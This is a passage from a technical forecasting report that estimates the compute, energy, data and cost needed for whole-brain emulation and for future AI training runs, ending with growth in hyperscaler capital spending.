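| Simplified neurons, limited by memory | 20,000 | \$40,000 | 17 | 38 | 72 |
| 500 electrical parts per neuron | 450,000 | \$900,000 | 25 | 55 | 105 |
| Level 5 of the 2008 roadmap | 150 million | \$300 million | 40 | 87 | 166 |
| Level 6, which adds chemistry | 150 billion | \$300 billion | 57 | 125 | 239 |

The second and third rows describe similar biology, since both models track voltages in many parts of each neuron. Their estimates differ about 300-fold because they are based on different assumptions about how much arithmetic this takes. So even a forecaster who knew which level of detail was necessary could be wrong about the date by more than a decade.

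A research project could pay much more than \$40 an hour. With \$1 billion a year, it could run a level 5 emulation continuously from about 2046 at the fastest of these rates, 2069 at the middle one and 2109 at the slowest. It could also run the emulation more slowly. The largest data centre has about a hundredth of the chips that level 5 needs, so it could in principle run the model at a hundredth of normal speed, taking more than three months to simulate a day. This doesn't help when memory is the limit, because a slow emulation needs as much memory as a fast one.

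### Human-scale simulations that already exist

A team at Fudan University in China ran the first simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. With neurons firing seven times a second on average, one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute. Schons reports that a run covering about five minutes of brain activity ran at 1/120 of real time, or about ten hours in total. The GPUs spent much of this time waiting for signals from one another. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), from the same project, also identifies memory and communication as the bottleneck, rather than arithmetic.

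The Fudan model resembled a human brain only in size. The team extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, and MRI is far too coarse to show individual neurons, let alone synapses. The model has about 560 synapses per neuron, while the 2025 estimate is based on 170 trillion synapses, or almost 2,000 per neuron.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, run on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program groups small messages travelling in the same direction. It also sends many spikes across the network before the simulated neurons need them, which is possible because real spikes take time to arrive. The simulation needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Together those nodes have about 2.7 petabytes, which is within the estimate of 1 to 3 petabytes.

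The run sustained $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the peak speed of the nodes it used. That peak may include matrix circuits, so the percentage may slightly understate the run's efficiency. If a detailed emulation also ran at 1 per cent of peak, it would need a hundred times as many chips as the table shows. This would add 12 years to the dates at the fastest rate of improvement and 48 at the slowest.

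One of CerebroSim's two compression methods would not work for a real brain. The program draws each synapse's target, strength and delay from a random number generator. Because the synapses never change, it can discard these values and regenerate them from the same starting number whenever a neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the model, the two methods together cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original. But a real person's wiring can't be regenerated from a short formula, and a simulation of a brain that learns has to store what has changed.

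Feng and colleagues left out learning because biologists don't know enough to set its parameters across the whole brain. They show the activity of 5,638 neurons under normal and epileptic conditions, and the patterns look plausible. They acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and real brain scans. The results contain no evidence that the model could see, remember or speak.

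More detailed simulations are still much smaller. On Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, another group simulated a mouse's cortex with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. A human brain has almost 10,000 times as many neurons. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a member of that group, told GeekWire that much better models would require far more data than researchers have now.

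Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a minimal brain emulation only if it includes nearly all of the brain's neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, a variety of cell types and activity on the timescale of spikes. The human-scale simulations meet the criteria for neuron count and timescale, but their wiring is largely invented.

### Whether ordinary chips can do it

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that superintelligence is impossible with present-day semiconductors because the computation would use far more energy than civilisation can supply. The argument starts from the efficiency of the brain, which uses 12 watts by the paper's figure, while the Frontier supercomputer uses 21 million.

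This claim is too strong when applied to brain emulation. Frontier performs about $8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s per watt, so $10^{19}$ FLOP/s, the 2025 estimate for updating every synapse at every step, would take about 125 megawatts, less than the largest AI data centres use. The 10,000 to 40,000 H100s in the less demanding version would draw 7 to 28 megawatts, at 700 watts each. Level 5 of the roadmap would take 125 gigawatts, a few per cent of the world's electricity. The claim holds for present-day chips only at level 6, which would take 125 terawatts, more than thirty times what the world's power stations produce.

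The shape of the hardware causes a different problem. The brain's wiring runs through three dimensions, whereas the circuits on an ordinary chip lie almost flat, and most signals in a large simulation have to travel from one chip to another. The Fudan run shows how much this can slow a simulation. CerebroSim avoided most of the delay by overlapping communication with computation, so better software can recover at least some of the lost time. Flat silicon makes emulation slow and expensive, but neither run suggests that it makes a simplified emulation impossible.

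### Measurements that nobody has

Schons points out that a computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, more than the worm *C. elegans* has. The worm's wiring is also known, yet the best models of it still reproduce only a few basic behaviours.

Researchers lack data on what the neurons do. A wiring diagram made with an electron microscope shows which neurons connect, but reveals little about the chemistry that determines how strongly they affect each other. To set those strengths in a simulation, researchers need recordings from living brains. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with those from Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

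| Animal | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 50% | about ten whole nervous systems |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 80% | whole brain imaged, corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1% | whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2% | 1 mm³ of cortex, partly corrected |
| Human | 86 billion | almost none | 1 mm³ of cortex, 104 neurons fully corrected |

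Even the good entries have serious gaps. Most of the large recordings track calcium, which rises when a neuron fires. They typically capture only 1 to 30 images a second, so a neuron can fire several times between images. The recordings last minutes or hours, and the animal usually has to keep its head still.

Recording has improved quickly, though. In the 1980s, researchers could sample about five cells 200 times a second. They can now sample a million cells 20 times a second, which is 20,000 times as much data. If this trend continued, researchers could sample every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second in the early 2050s, and every neuron in a human around 2080. Schons doubts the trend will last. He thinks whole-brain recording in mice may not be possible until late this century, if ever, because light can't reach far into a large brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

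Most plans for a human emulation therefore try to avoid recording the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues propose that researchers first map and record small animals completely, then use the data to learn rules for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Researchers could then apply these rules to a dead human brain, which can be scanned as slowly as necessary.

The fruit fly is a promising place to start because only about 0.01 per cent of its pairs of neurons are connected. If unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, researchers need to run only about one in 10,000 of the possible experiments. A fly model published in 2024 used the fly brain's real wiring and correctly predicted responses to sugar. But its developers had silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model could not learn or fly. Nobody knows whether rules learned from flies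 or fish would apply to people.

### The cost of a human wiring diagram

The first worm connectome cost about \$16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects in small animals cost about \$100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and correcting the computer's tracing errors alone costs about \$1,000 per neuron. At that price, a human brain would cost \$86 trillion. The cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent to bring the total down to \$1 billion.

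That is a 100,000-fold reduction from the mouse price. The drop from \$16,500 to \$100 was 165-fold and took about four decades, so at the same pace the remaining reduction would take another 90 years.

Automation could make mapping the brain much faster. Google's PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to recognise plausible neuron shapes, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Another method gives each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels, so a computer can follow it more easily. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and can also show which proteins they contain.

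In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost \$7–21 billion for proofreading alone. Schons now thinks five years and \$100 million might be enough. He estimates that the first human connectome will cost about \$100 billion, or a little over a dollar per neuron, assuming that computers do nearly all of the proofreading.

The scan would also produce 1 to 1.4 zettabytes of data (1 to 1.4 billion terabytes) at a resolution of 10 nanometres and one byte per point. At that resolution, a cubic millimetre contains $10^{15}$ points, and a human brain has a volume of 1 to 1.4 million cubic millimetres. The longer version of the 2025 report gives 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which matches two bytes per point. The best compression reported so far, 128-fold, would reduce the smaller estimate to about 8 to 11 exabytes (8 to 11 million terabytes), still thousands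 of times the memory needed to run the simplified emulation.

### What experts expect

| Forecast | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, if emulation succeeds | not estimated | 2064 |
| Igarashi | about 2034 | probably after 2044 |
| Schons | 2030s | late 2040s |
| Survey of neuroscientists | 2065 | 2125 |

The forecasters define a successful brain simulation differently. Igarashi's *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* extrapolates trends in computing and measurement to a cellular-level simulation, which need not reproduce a particular animal. Schons expects the first human model to combine data from many brains, so it would not reproduce any one person's. He calls his dates optimistic and makes them conditional on success with a much smaller brain. He also allows for costs ten times higher and a delay of another 20 to 50 years for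 the human model.

The neuroscientists' dates come from *What are memories made of?*, a survey about the physical basis of memory. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of a human brain emulation by 2075 and a 90 per cent chance by 2200. The survey offered widely spaced dates, with none between 2095 and 2125, so the median of 2125 is approximate.

The neuroscientists' median date for emulating the worm was 2045, even though a cheap computer is already powerful enough to simulate its nervous system. They evidently don't expect faster chips to solve the problem. Their date for a human may be too late if automated scanning works as well as Schons hopes, but his estimate of the late 2040s requires every stage of an untested process to succeed within about twenty years. A faithful human emulation by the mid-2050s looks possible but unlikely.

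### Whether general AI would come first

Most forecasts put general AI earlier than these dates. Cotra's 2022 median for transformative AI was 2040, and Epoch's Direct Approach gives 2029. One reason is that AI developers don't need to scan a brain. Another is that AI may need far less hardware. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a single H100 has the arithmetic speed needed to match the brain's abilities, while even the simplified emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s.

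*Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI*, by a member of the Fudan project, proposes the opposite order, in which brain simulation leads to general AI. The project has shown that the computing is feasible, but its simulations have not demonstrated general intelligence, and language models already do much useful intellectual work without copying the brain's wiring. For emulation to come first, AI progress would have to stall for decades while neuroscience sped up.

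If general AI arrives first, it could remove some of the obstacles by tracing neurons without human help, designing better experiments and fitting the models to the data. It might also bring in money. Schons estimates that the world spent about \$8 billion on basic neuroscience in ten years, which is roughly what is now invested in AI every three days. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

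Schons is sceptical that AI would speed up the whole process to the same degree, because so much of it is physical. Technicians have to preserve, slice, stain and image the tissue, and the chemical steps can't be hurried. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers who found they had missed an important protein would have to start again with another one. They would also want to succeed with a mouse before attempting a human. Testing whether an emulation learns normally over months would take months, unless it ran faster than a real brain.

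Advanced AI would also weaken the commercial case for emulation. A company would have little reason to spend \$40,000 an hour on an emulated person if an AI system could do the same intellectual work on a few chips. The remaining customers would be those who specifically need an emulated brain, such as medical researchers and people who hope to preserve themselves.

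## Energy supply and the physical limits of efficient computing

Every operation on a chip takes energy. If a data centre draws $P$ watts for $T$ seconds and performs $\eta$ FLOP per joule, it can complete a training run of

$$C = P \times T \times \eta.$$

Developers have little reason to make runs longer than about nine months, so over decades almost all growth in training compute has to come from more power or better efficiency.

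A working data centre is much less efficient than its chips' specifications suggest. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and draws 700 watts, which is $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per joule. Epoch AI puts the total at 1,700 watts per chip after adding the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. At 30 per cent utilisation, the whole site therefore manages

$$\frac{0.3 \times 10^{15}}{1{,}700} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{11}\ \text{FLOP per joule},$$

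an eighth of the specified figure. At this rate, Grok 4's estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would take about 330 megawatts for 100 days. According to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute, the Memphis site where xAI trained the model had a peak capacity of 150 megawatts, and xAI expected it to draw 300 after an expansion. The estimate is therefore about the right size.

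### Power for the largest run in 2030

Power demand grows more slowly than training compute because runs have become longer and chips more efficient. If compute grows 4× a year, run length 1.26× and efficiency 1.4×, power grows by

$$\frac{4}{1.26 \times 1.4} \approx 2.3$$

times a year. For its forecast, which it produced with Epoch AI, EPRI lets compute grow 3.6–4.9× a year and efficiency 1.33–1.52×. It lets run length grow only 1.1–1.2×, because runs are approaching their longest useful length. Random draws from these ranges mostly give growth in power of 2.2–2.9× a year. The largest run would then need 1–2 gigawatts (GW) by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, compared with about 0.1 GW in early 2025.

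Epoch AI had earlier estimated 6 GW for the $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP run that it considers feasible by 2030. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training used 27 MW. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expects chips to be 4 times as efficient by then, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and the run to last 3 times as long. Power would therefore rise only about 200-fold. EPRI's range extends much higher partly because its runs are larger. Growth of 4.2× a year from Grok 3's estimated $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in February 2025 leads to about $5 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in early 2030.

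EPRI did not model whether anyone can supply this much power, and it says it is unclear whether a 10 GW run will be feasible by 2030. It also cautions that the three growth rates affect one another. If runs stop getting longer, developers might accept slower growth in compute instead of building bigger sites. More efficient chips might lead them to do more computation with the same power.

A single site on this scale would be new. Aluminium smelters, among the most energy-intensive facilities today, use up to about 1 GW. The Grand Coulee Dam, the largest power plant in the United States, has a capacity of 6.8 GW.

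### Data centres and the grid

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The report projected 950 TWh for 2030. The IEA's newer *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects 1,000 TWh, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees \$4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* puts data centre capacity at 120 GW now, with another 120 GW by 2030. The IEA also tracks 93 large AI sites, whose combined capacity has risen from under 2 GW to about 17 GW in two years and would reach about 50 GW if their owners finish them.

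A 6 GW run lasting 300 days would use 43 TWh. That is about 4 per cent of the IEA's figure for data centres in 2030, and 0.15 per cent of the 28,600 TWh the world consumed in 2025 (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, 2026). Delivering electricity for the largest run to the right place in time is much harder than generating enough of it.

A company can open a data centre in two to three years, but the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* notes that energy infrastructure usually takes longer. Epoch AI found that new US power plants were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection. Transmission lines typically took about ten years to complete, and transformers could take two years to arrive. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists gas turbines as a bottleneck, along with memory and advanced packaging for chips.

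Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large electricity users are waiting to connect to the grid, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). The IEA estimates that annual grid spending has to rise by about half from \$400 billion to meet the demand it expects by 2030. The data centres planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply at peak. The IEA doesn't expect companies to build all of them, so the plans overstate the shortage.

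Some US developers are avoiding the wait for a grid connection by building gas-fired generators next to their data centres. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of such plants to power data centres by 2030, but satellite images show that only about a fifth of the US projects have started clearing land or building. To supply power reliably without the grid, developers have to install 30–70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre needs. Turbine orders rose 70 per cent in 2025, so these developers could easily end up waiting for turbines instead.

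AI data centres are also difficult to supply because their demand can swing by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second. Batteries have to smooth out these swings. The IEA suggests that grid operators could connect data centres sooner if the owners agree to cut their demand when supplies are tight.

### Building more power, or spreading the run out

Epoch found that electricity would be the first limit on training. It expected a single campus to obtain 1–5 GW by 2030, but the training run it considered would need about 6 GW. Recent US power stations above 3 GW took around five years to build.

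The case for optimism is that power is cheap compared with chips. An H100 costs about \$30,000 and needs 1.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI estimates that building a gas plant costs \$900 per kilowatt, or \$2,500 with carbon capture, so generating capacity for one chip costs roughly \$1,500 to \$4,000. Fuel and other running costs add about \$2,000. Paying for all its own power plants would therefore raise a developer's hardware costs by only about 20 per cent. This figure should rise to about 40 per cent by 2030, because the price of computation is falling faster than its energy use. A dollar would then buy chips that perform 8 times as much computation with a quarter of the energy per operation, so they would use twice as much power.

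Building on this scale has precedents. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year, and gas and solar plants can be built in less than two years. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity over the next ten years, according to Infobae. Much of that will be solar, which produces far less on average than its rated capacity. Epoch thinks supplying more than about 100 GW for AI would take an unprecedented effort, including new pipelines and gas wells.

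Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centres in different metropolitan areas, and EPRI reports that clusters 15 to 50 miles apart have worked together. The sites process different batches of data, then exchange their updates to the model before starting the next batch. This exchange creates two possible limits:

- **Delay.** In a loop of optical fibre 11,000 km long, enough to connect the main US data centres, an exchange takes at least 0.11 seconds because of the speed of light in glass. A 300-day run could still make 240 million updates. With batches of 60 million tokens, Epoch AI calculates that this is enough for $6 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP.
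- **Bandwidth.** For a model with 16 trillion parameters, one present-day network switch would need about 5 seconds per exchange, which would limit the run to $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. Using many switches in parallel and improving them at the usual rate raises the limit to between $3 \times 10^{29}$ and $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP by 2030.

Neither limit rules out the 2030 run. Epoch estimated that one developer could assemble 2–45 GW across the United States, with a central estimate of about 8 GW. The newer data support this. If AI facilities account for three quarters of the 120 GW that the IEA expects companies to add by 2030, a 6 GW run needs about 7 per cent of the new AI capacity. A shortage of power therefore seems more likely to delay the largest run by a year or two, or to make the developer split it between sites, than to prevent it. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the IEA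 expects to last until at least the end of 2027, could be just as restrictive.

### Why chips will stop saving energy so quickly

From 1946 to 2000, the number of operations computers could perform per joule doubled every 1.5 years (about 1.6× a year). Since then it has doubled every 2.7 years (1.3× a year). *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites these figures from earlier work. CMOS is the type of circuit that nearly all digital chips use, and the paper is the source of the common claim that their energy efficiency can improve only about another 200-fold.

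A chip uses most of its energy to charge and discharge transistors and the wires between them. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but shrinking them does little to reduce the charge that each centimetre of wire holds. Wires therefore use a growing share of the energy. Lowering the voltage saves energy in both, because the energy needed to charge a wire falls with the square of the voltage. But transistors leak current when they are off. In the circuits that researchers have tested, lowering the voltage below roughly 0.2 volts wastes more energy through leakage than it saves. Present chips run at about 0.7 volts.

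Ho and colleagues put these effects into a formula for the energy of one FLOP:

$$E = n\,q + n\,c\,\ell\,V^2.$$

The first term is for transistors and the second for wires. They estimated how far engineers could eventually push each input:

| Input | Range at the limit |
|---|---|
| $n$, transistors switched (and wires charged) per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 |
| $q$, energy to switch a transistor | $3 \times 10^{-20}$ to $10^{-18}$ joules |
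| $c$, capacitance of a metre of wire | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ to $2 \times 10^{-10}$ farads |
| $\ell$, length of wire per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| $V$, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The range for $n$ comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which takes about 300 transistors. If only a tenth of them switch in a typical cycle, $n$ is 30. If all of them switch and the circuitry that controls the calculation raises the total tenfold, $n$ is 3,000. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle, although a 16-bit multiplier should need only around 4,800. Some of the extra transistors serve other number formats, but Ho and colleagues still estimate about a tenfold overhead.

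If every input is at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, each term is about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ joules, and the chip performs about $9 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from all the ranges. In many of these draws, one of the two terms dominates the total, so their central estimate is lower, at $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per joule.

This ceiling is for 4-bit arithmetic. A simple multiplier needs four times as many transistors when the numbers have twice as many bits, so the ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic is one sixteenth as high, or $2.9 \times 10^{14}$. The H100 reaches $1.4 \times 10^{12}$, so the remaining gain is 207-fold. The standard deviation is a factor of 5, so a final gain of 40-fold or 1,000-fold would not be surprising.

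Epoch measured efficiency gains of 1.28× a year for AI chips. At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take about 22 years, so chips would reach the ceiling around 2044, counting from the H100's release in 2022. At the 1.4× a year that EPRI gives for the most widely used AI chips, they would reach it around 2038. Progress would probably slow before then, since the last improvements require nearly everything on the chip to be close to ideal. A projection to the mid-2050s therefore can't assume that efficiency will grow at its present rate throughout, unless a different kind of hardware replaces today's.

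The calculation doesn't cover several possible ways to make computing more efficient. Light could carry signals between parts of a chip, circuits could do arithmetic where they store data, and analogue devices could replace some digital ones. The first two would target the energy used to move data, which in present chips is far higher than the energy used for arithmetic. Ho and colleagues give about $1.5 \times 10^{-13}$ joules for a 16-bit FLOP, but $5 \times 10^{-12}$ joules to fetch a single bit from main memory.

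### The Landauer limit

Thermodynamics sets a more general limit. A bit of memory can be 0 or 1. Erasing it puts it into a known state whatever it held before, so two possible states become one and the memory's entropy falls by $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the computer has to release at least the same amount into its surroundings as heat. At temperature $T$ the minimum energy is

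$$k T \ln 2 = (1.38 \times 10^{-23}) \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

at room temperature, or 300 kelvin. A joule is therefore enough to erase at most about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits. Ho and colleagues print $4 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, which is the value of $kT$ without the factor of $\ln 2$, but the slip is much smaller than the uncertainty in their inputs.

To turn this into a limit on FLOP, one has to decide how many bits an operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher presents as a rough research note, reasons that multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and leaves 8. The operation loses at least 8 bits, which the note rounds up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. With $3 \times 10^{20}$ erasures per joule, the ceiling is

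$$\frac{3 \times 10^{20}}{10} = 3 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP per joule}.$$

Forethought compares this with about $10^{13}$ FLOP per joule for today's chips, which leaves room for efficiency to improve by 6.5 orders of magnitude. That figure for today's chips is too high for 8-bit arithmetic. By EPRI's figures, Nvidia's B200 is 62 per cent more efficient than the H100, which puts the B200 at $2.3 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic. It would reach about $9 \times 10^{12}$ only with 4-bit numbers.

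Real circuits could not get close to this ceiling. A transistor whose two states differ by only $kT \ln 2$ would flip at random from the heat around it, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. A multiplier also discards information at many gates. With their most favourable values for transistors, 30 switches per operation at $3 \times 10^{-20}$ joules each, a chip could perform $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ 4-bit operations per joule even if its wires used no energy. Cooling the chip would not help, since a refrigerator on Earth would use at least as much energy as the chip saved.

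### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. An AND gate does this, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate's output contains enough information to recover its inputs. A reversible computer could run a calculation, copy the answer, then run the calculation in reverse to clear its working memory. In principle, only the copied answer would eventually have to be erased.

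To save energy this way, the circuit must also recover the energy stored as charge in its transistors and wires. Ordinary chips discharge them abruptly and lose nearly all of this energy as heat. An adiabatic circuit moves the charge gradually and can recover most of the energy. Ho and colleagues leave such circuits out of their estimate because chips would need substantial redesign, partly to keep signals synchronised.

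With slower switching, a chip also does less work each second. In the simplest adiabatic circuits, taking twice as long over each step halves the energy lost, but a developer then needs twice as many circuits to finish a run on time. This would be worthwhile if chips became very cheap and energy remained expensive, but chips currently cost much more than the electricity they use. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years takes about \$3,000 of electricity, a tenth of its purchase price. Forethought mentions that reversible computing could exceed its ceiling but does not estimate by how much.

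### How close the brain is to the limit

People sometimes use the brain as evidence of what physics allows, but estimates of its efficiency vary as much as estimates of its computing power. If it performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s on 20 watts, as in Carlsmith's central estimate, it gets $5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per joule. That is about 35 times better than an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and 600,000 times below Forethought's ceiling. The brain's figure is also below the 16-bit ceiling for ordinary chips, so engineers could eventually build a machine more efficient than the brain without any new technology.

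Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, which is $5 \times 10^{18}$ to $5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per joule. The upper efficiency figure is slightly above Forethought's ceiling, and even the lower one is about 1,000 times that of the best 4-bit chip that Ho and colleagues consider likely. On that view, the brain is about as efficient as ordinary physics permits, and a conventional computer that matched its speed would use at least 20 kilowatts.

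Comparing the brain and chips by energy per signal avoids the question of how many FLOP a signal is equivalent to. Carlsmith's ranges for synapse counts and firing rates imply $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals across synapses each second. At the brain's 20 watts, each signal uses between $2 \times 10^{-14}$ and $2 \times 10^{-12}$ joules. Sending one bit across a present-day chip falls within that range, at about $6 \times 10^{-13}$ joules. Each signal in the brain uses at least several million times the energy needed to erase a bit, although it may do more than process one bit.

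This comparison makes it unlikely that the brain operates near the Landauer limit. The brain may still be close to the best that evolution could do with slow, leaky biological wiring, but that is little evidence of how efficient other materials could be.

### How much energy is available

Forethought also estimates that AI could eventually use about 300,000 times as much power as it does now. It puts AI's current share of world electricity at 0.1–0.3 per cent and supposes that this share could increase 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could then raise the economy's total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Collecting all of the Sun's output in space would multiply that by another billion.

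Power use starts at 0.2 per cent of the world's average electricity use of about 3,300 GW. Its physical ceiling on Earth is about 2 million GW, or 1 per cent of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. This ceiling does not account for the cost of solar panels or other uses of the land. At $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per joule, that much power would be enough for a 100-day training run of about $5 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP.

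### Testing the runs projected for 2056

The projection to 2056 ended at $3 \times 10^{47}$ FLOP with growth of 5× a year and at $6 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP in the slower case. The table shows the power each run would need if it lasted 100 days, its chips ran at full speed, and cooling and other equipment used no energy. It also includes the continuation of Nesov's argument and the median of Epoch's 2022 simulation.

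| Run in 2056 | Today's $10^{13}$ FLOP per joule | Limit for 16-bit chips | Limit for 4-bit chips | Forethought's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower case, $6 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP | 690 GW | 24 GW | 1.5 GW | 0.0002 GW |
| Nesov's argument, $6 \times 10^{32}$ | 6,900 GW | 240 GW | 15 GW | 0.002 GW |
| Epoch's 2022 median, $10^{37}$ | $10^{8}$ GW | 4 million GW | 250,000 GW | 39 GW |
| Growth of 5× a year, $3 \times 10^{47}$ | $3 \times 10^{18}$ GW | $10^{17}$ GW | $7 \times 10^{15}$ GW | $10^{12}$ GW |

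With today's chips, the slower case would need 690 GW, about a fifth of the world's electricity use. A 200-fold gain in efficiency would reduce this to 3.5 GW, less than Epoch expects the largest training run to use in 2030.

That calculation works only for 4-bit arithmetic. Multiplying $10^{13}$ by 200 gives $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per joule, but the estimated ceiling is $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ for 8-bit chips and $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ for 16-bit ones. A run of the same size would need at least 6 GW in 8-bit arithmetic and 24 GW in 16-bit. Since FLOP counts don't reflect precision, the minimum power implied by a forecast in FLOP alone can differ 16-fold between 4-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. On existing chips, halving the number of bits roughly doubles speed, which is a smaller gain than the theory predicts. According to EPRI, lower precision can also make training less effective.

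Epoch's 6 GW run in 2030 is a more realistic starting point, because it includes cooling, networks and idle chips. In the slower case, compute grows 287-fold from there. If efficiency did not improve after 2030, the 2056 run would need about 1,700 GW, or half of the world's present electricity use. But Epoch expects chips to have gained only a factor of 4 of the 207-fold improvement by 2030. With the remaining 50-fold gain, the run would need about 33 GW, and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers would lower this to between 8 and 17 GW. Such runs would need very large sites, or groups of sites, but the IEA expects the world's data centres to add several times as much capacity by 2030.

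Energy is a much more serious objection to Epoch's 2022 simulation, which did not explicitly account for energy limits. Even with the best 4-bit chips, its median projection for 2056 would require about 75 times the world's present electricity supply. Reaching it would mean replacing today's chip technology within thirty years.

The run of $3 \times 10^{47}$ FLOP is impossible for any civilisation confined to Earth's energy, unless reversible computing works extremely well. At Forethought's efficiency ceiling, the run would take $10^{28}$ joules. All the sunlight reaching Earth, about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts, would take about 1,800 years to supply that much energy. The Sun emits that much in under half a minute, so collectors in space could provide it in principle. With the best 16-bit chips that Ho and colleagues expect, the run would use about a month of the Sun's entire output.

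If training compute grew 5× a year, it would reach the limits of today's electricity supply long before 2056. Starting from $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in 2030, by about 2038 a 100-day training run would need all the electricity that the world now produces, even if every chip had already reached the 4-bit limit.

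## Hardware cost, chip factories and building time

On the fastest projections, developers would run out of money before they ran out of electricity. Much of the money now comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), their combined capital spending (on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres) exceeded \$210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and they expect to spend \$720–740 billion over the whole year.

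### How soon spending would outgrow the economy

The world economy should produce about \$123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses projections from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The four companies are therefore spending about 0.59 per cent of world output. The IMF expects the economy to grow 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2027, as Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* reports. If spending grows by a factor $g$ each year and the economy by 3 per cent, the share of output after $t$ years is

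$$s = 0.59\% \times \left(\frac{g}{1.03}\right)^{t}.$$

The table applies this to three growth rates. The middle one comes from Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which also counts Oracle. The lowest is the rate needed to reach \$1 trillion in 2027, which Fitzgerald considers likely.

| Growth in spending | Basis | Passes 1% of world output | Passes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
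| 1.84× a year | third quarter of 2026 | 2027 | 2031 |
| 1.7× a year | average since GPT-4 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 1.37× a year | \$1 trillion in 2027 | 2028 | 2036 |

If their spending grew 1.7× a year, the four companies would be spending more than the world's output by 2037. These dates are approximate. The spending figures include inflation and the economic growth figures don't, but correcting for this moves each date by a year at most. The spending figures also include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out other companies' AI spending. Total AI investment is already close to 1 per cent of world output.

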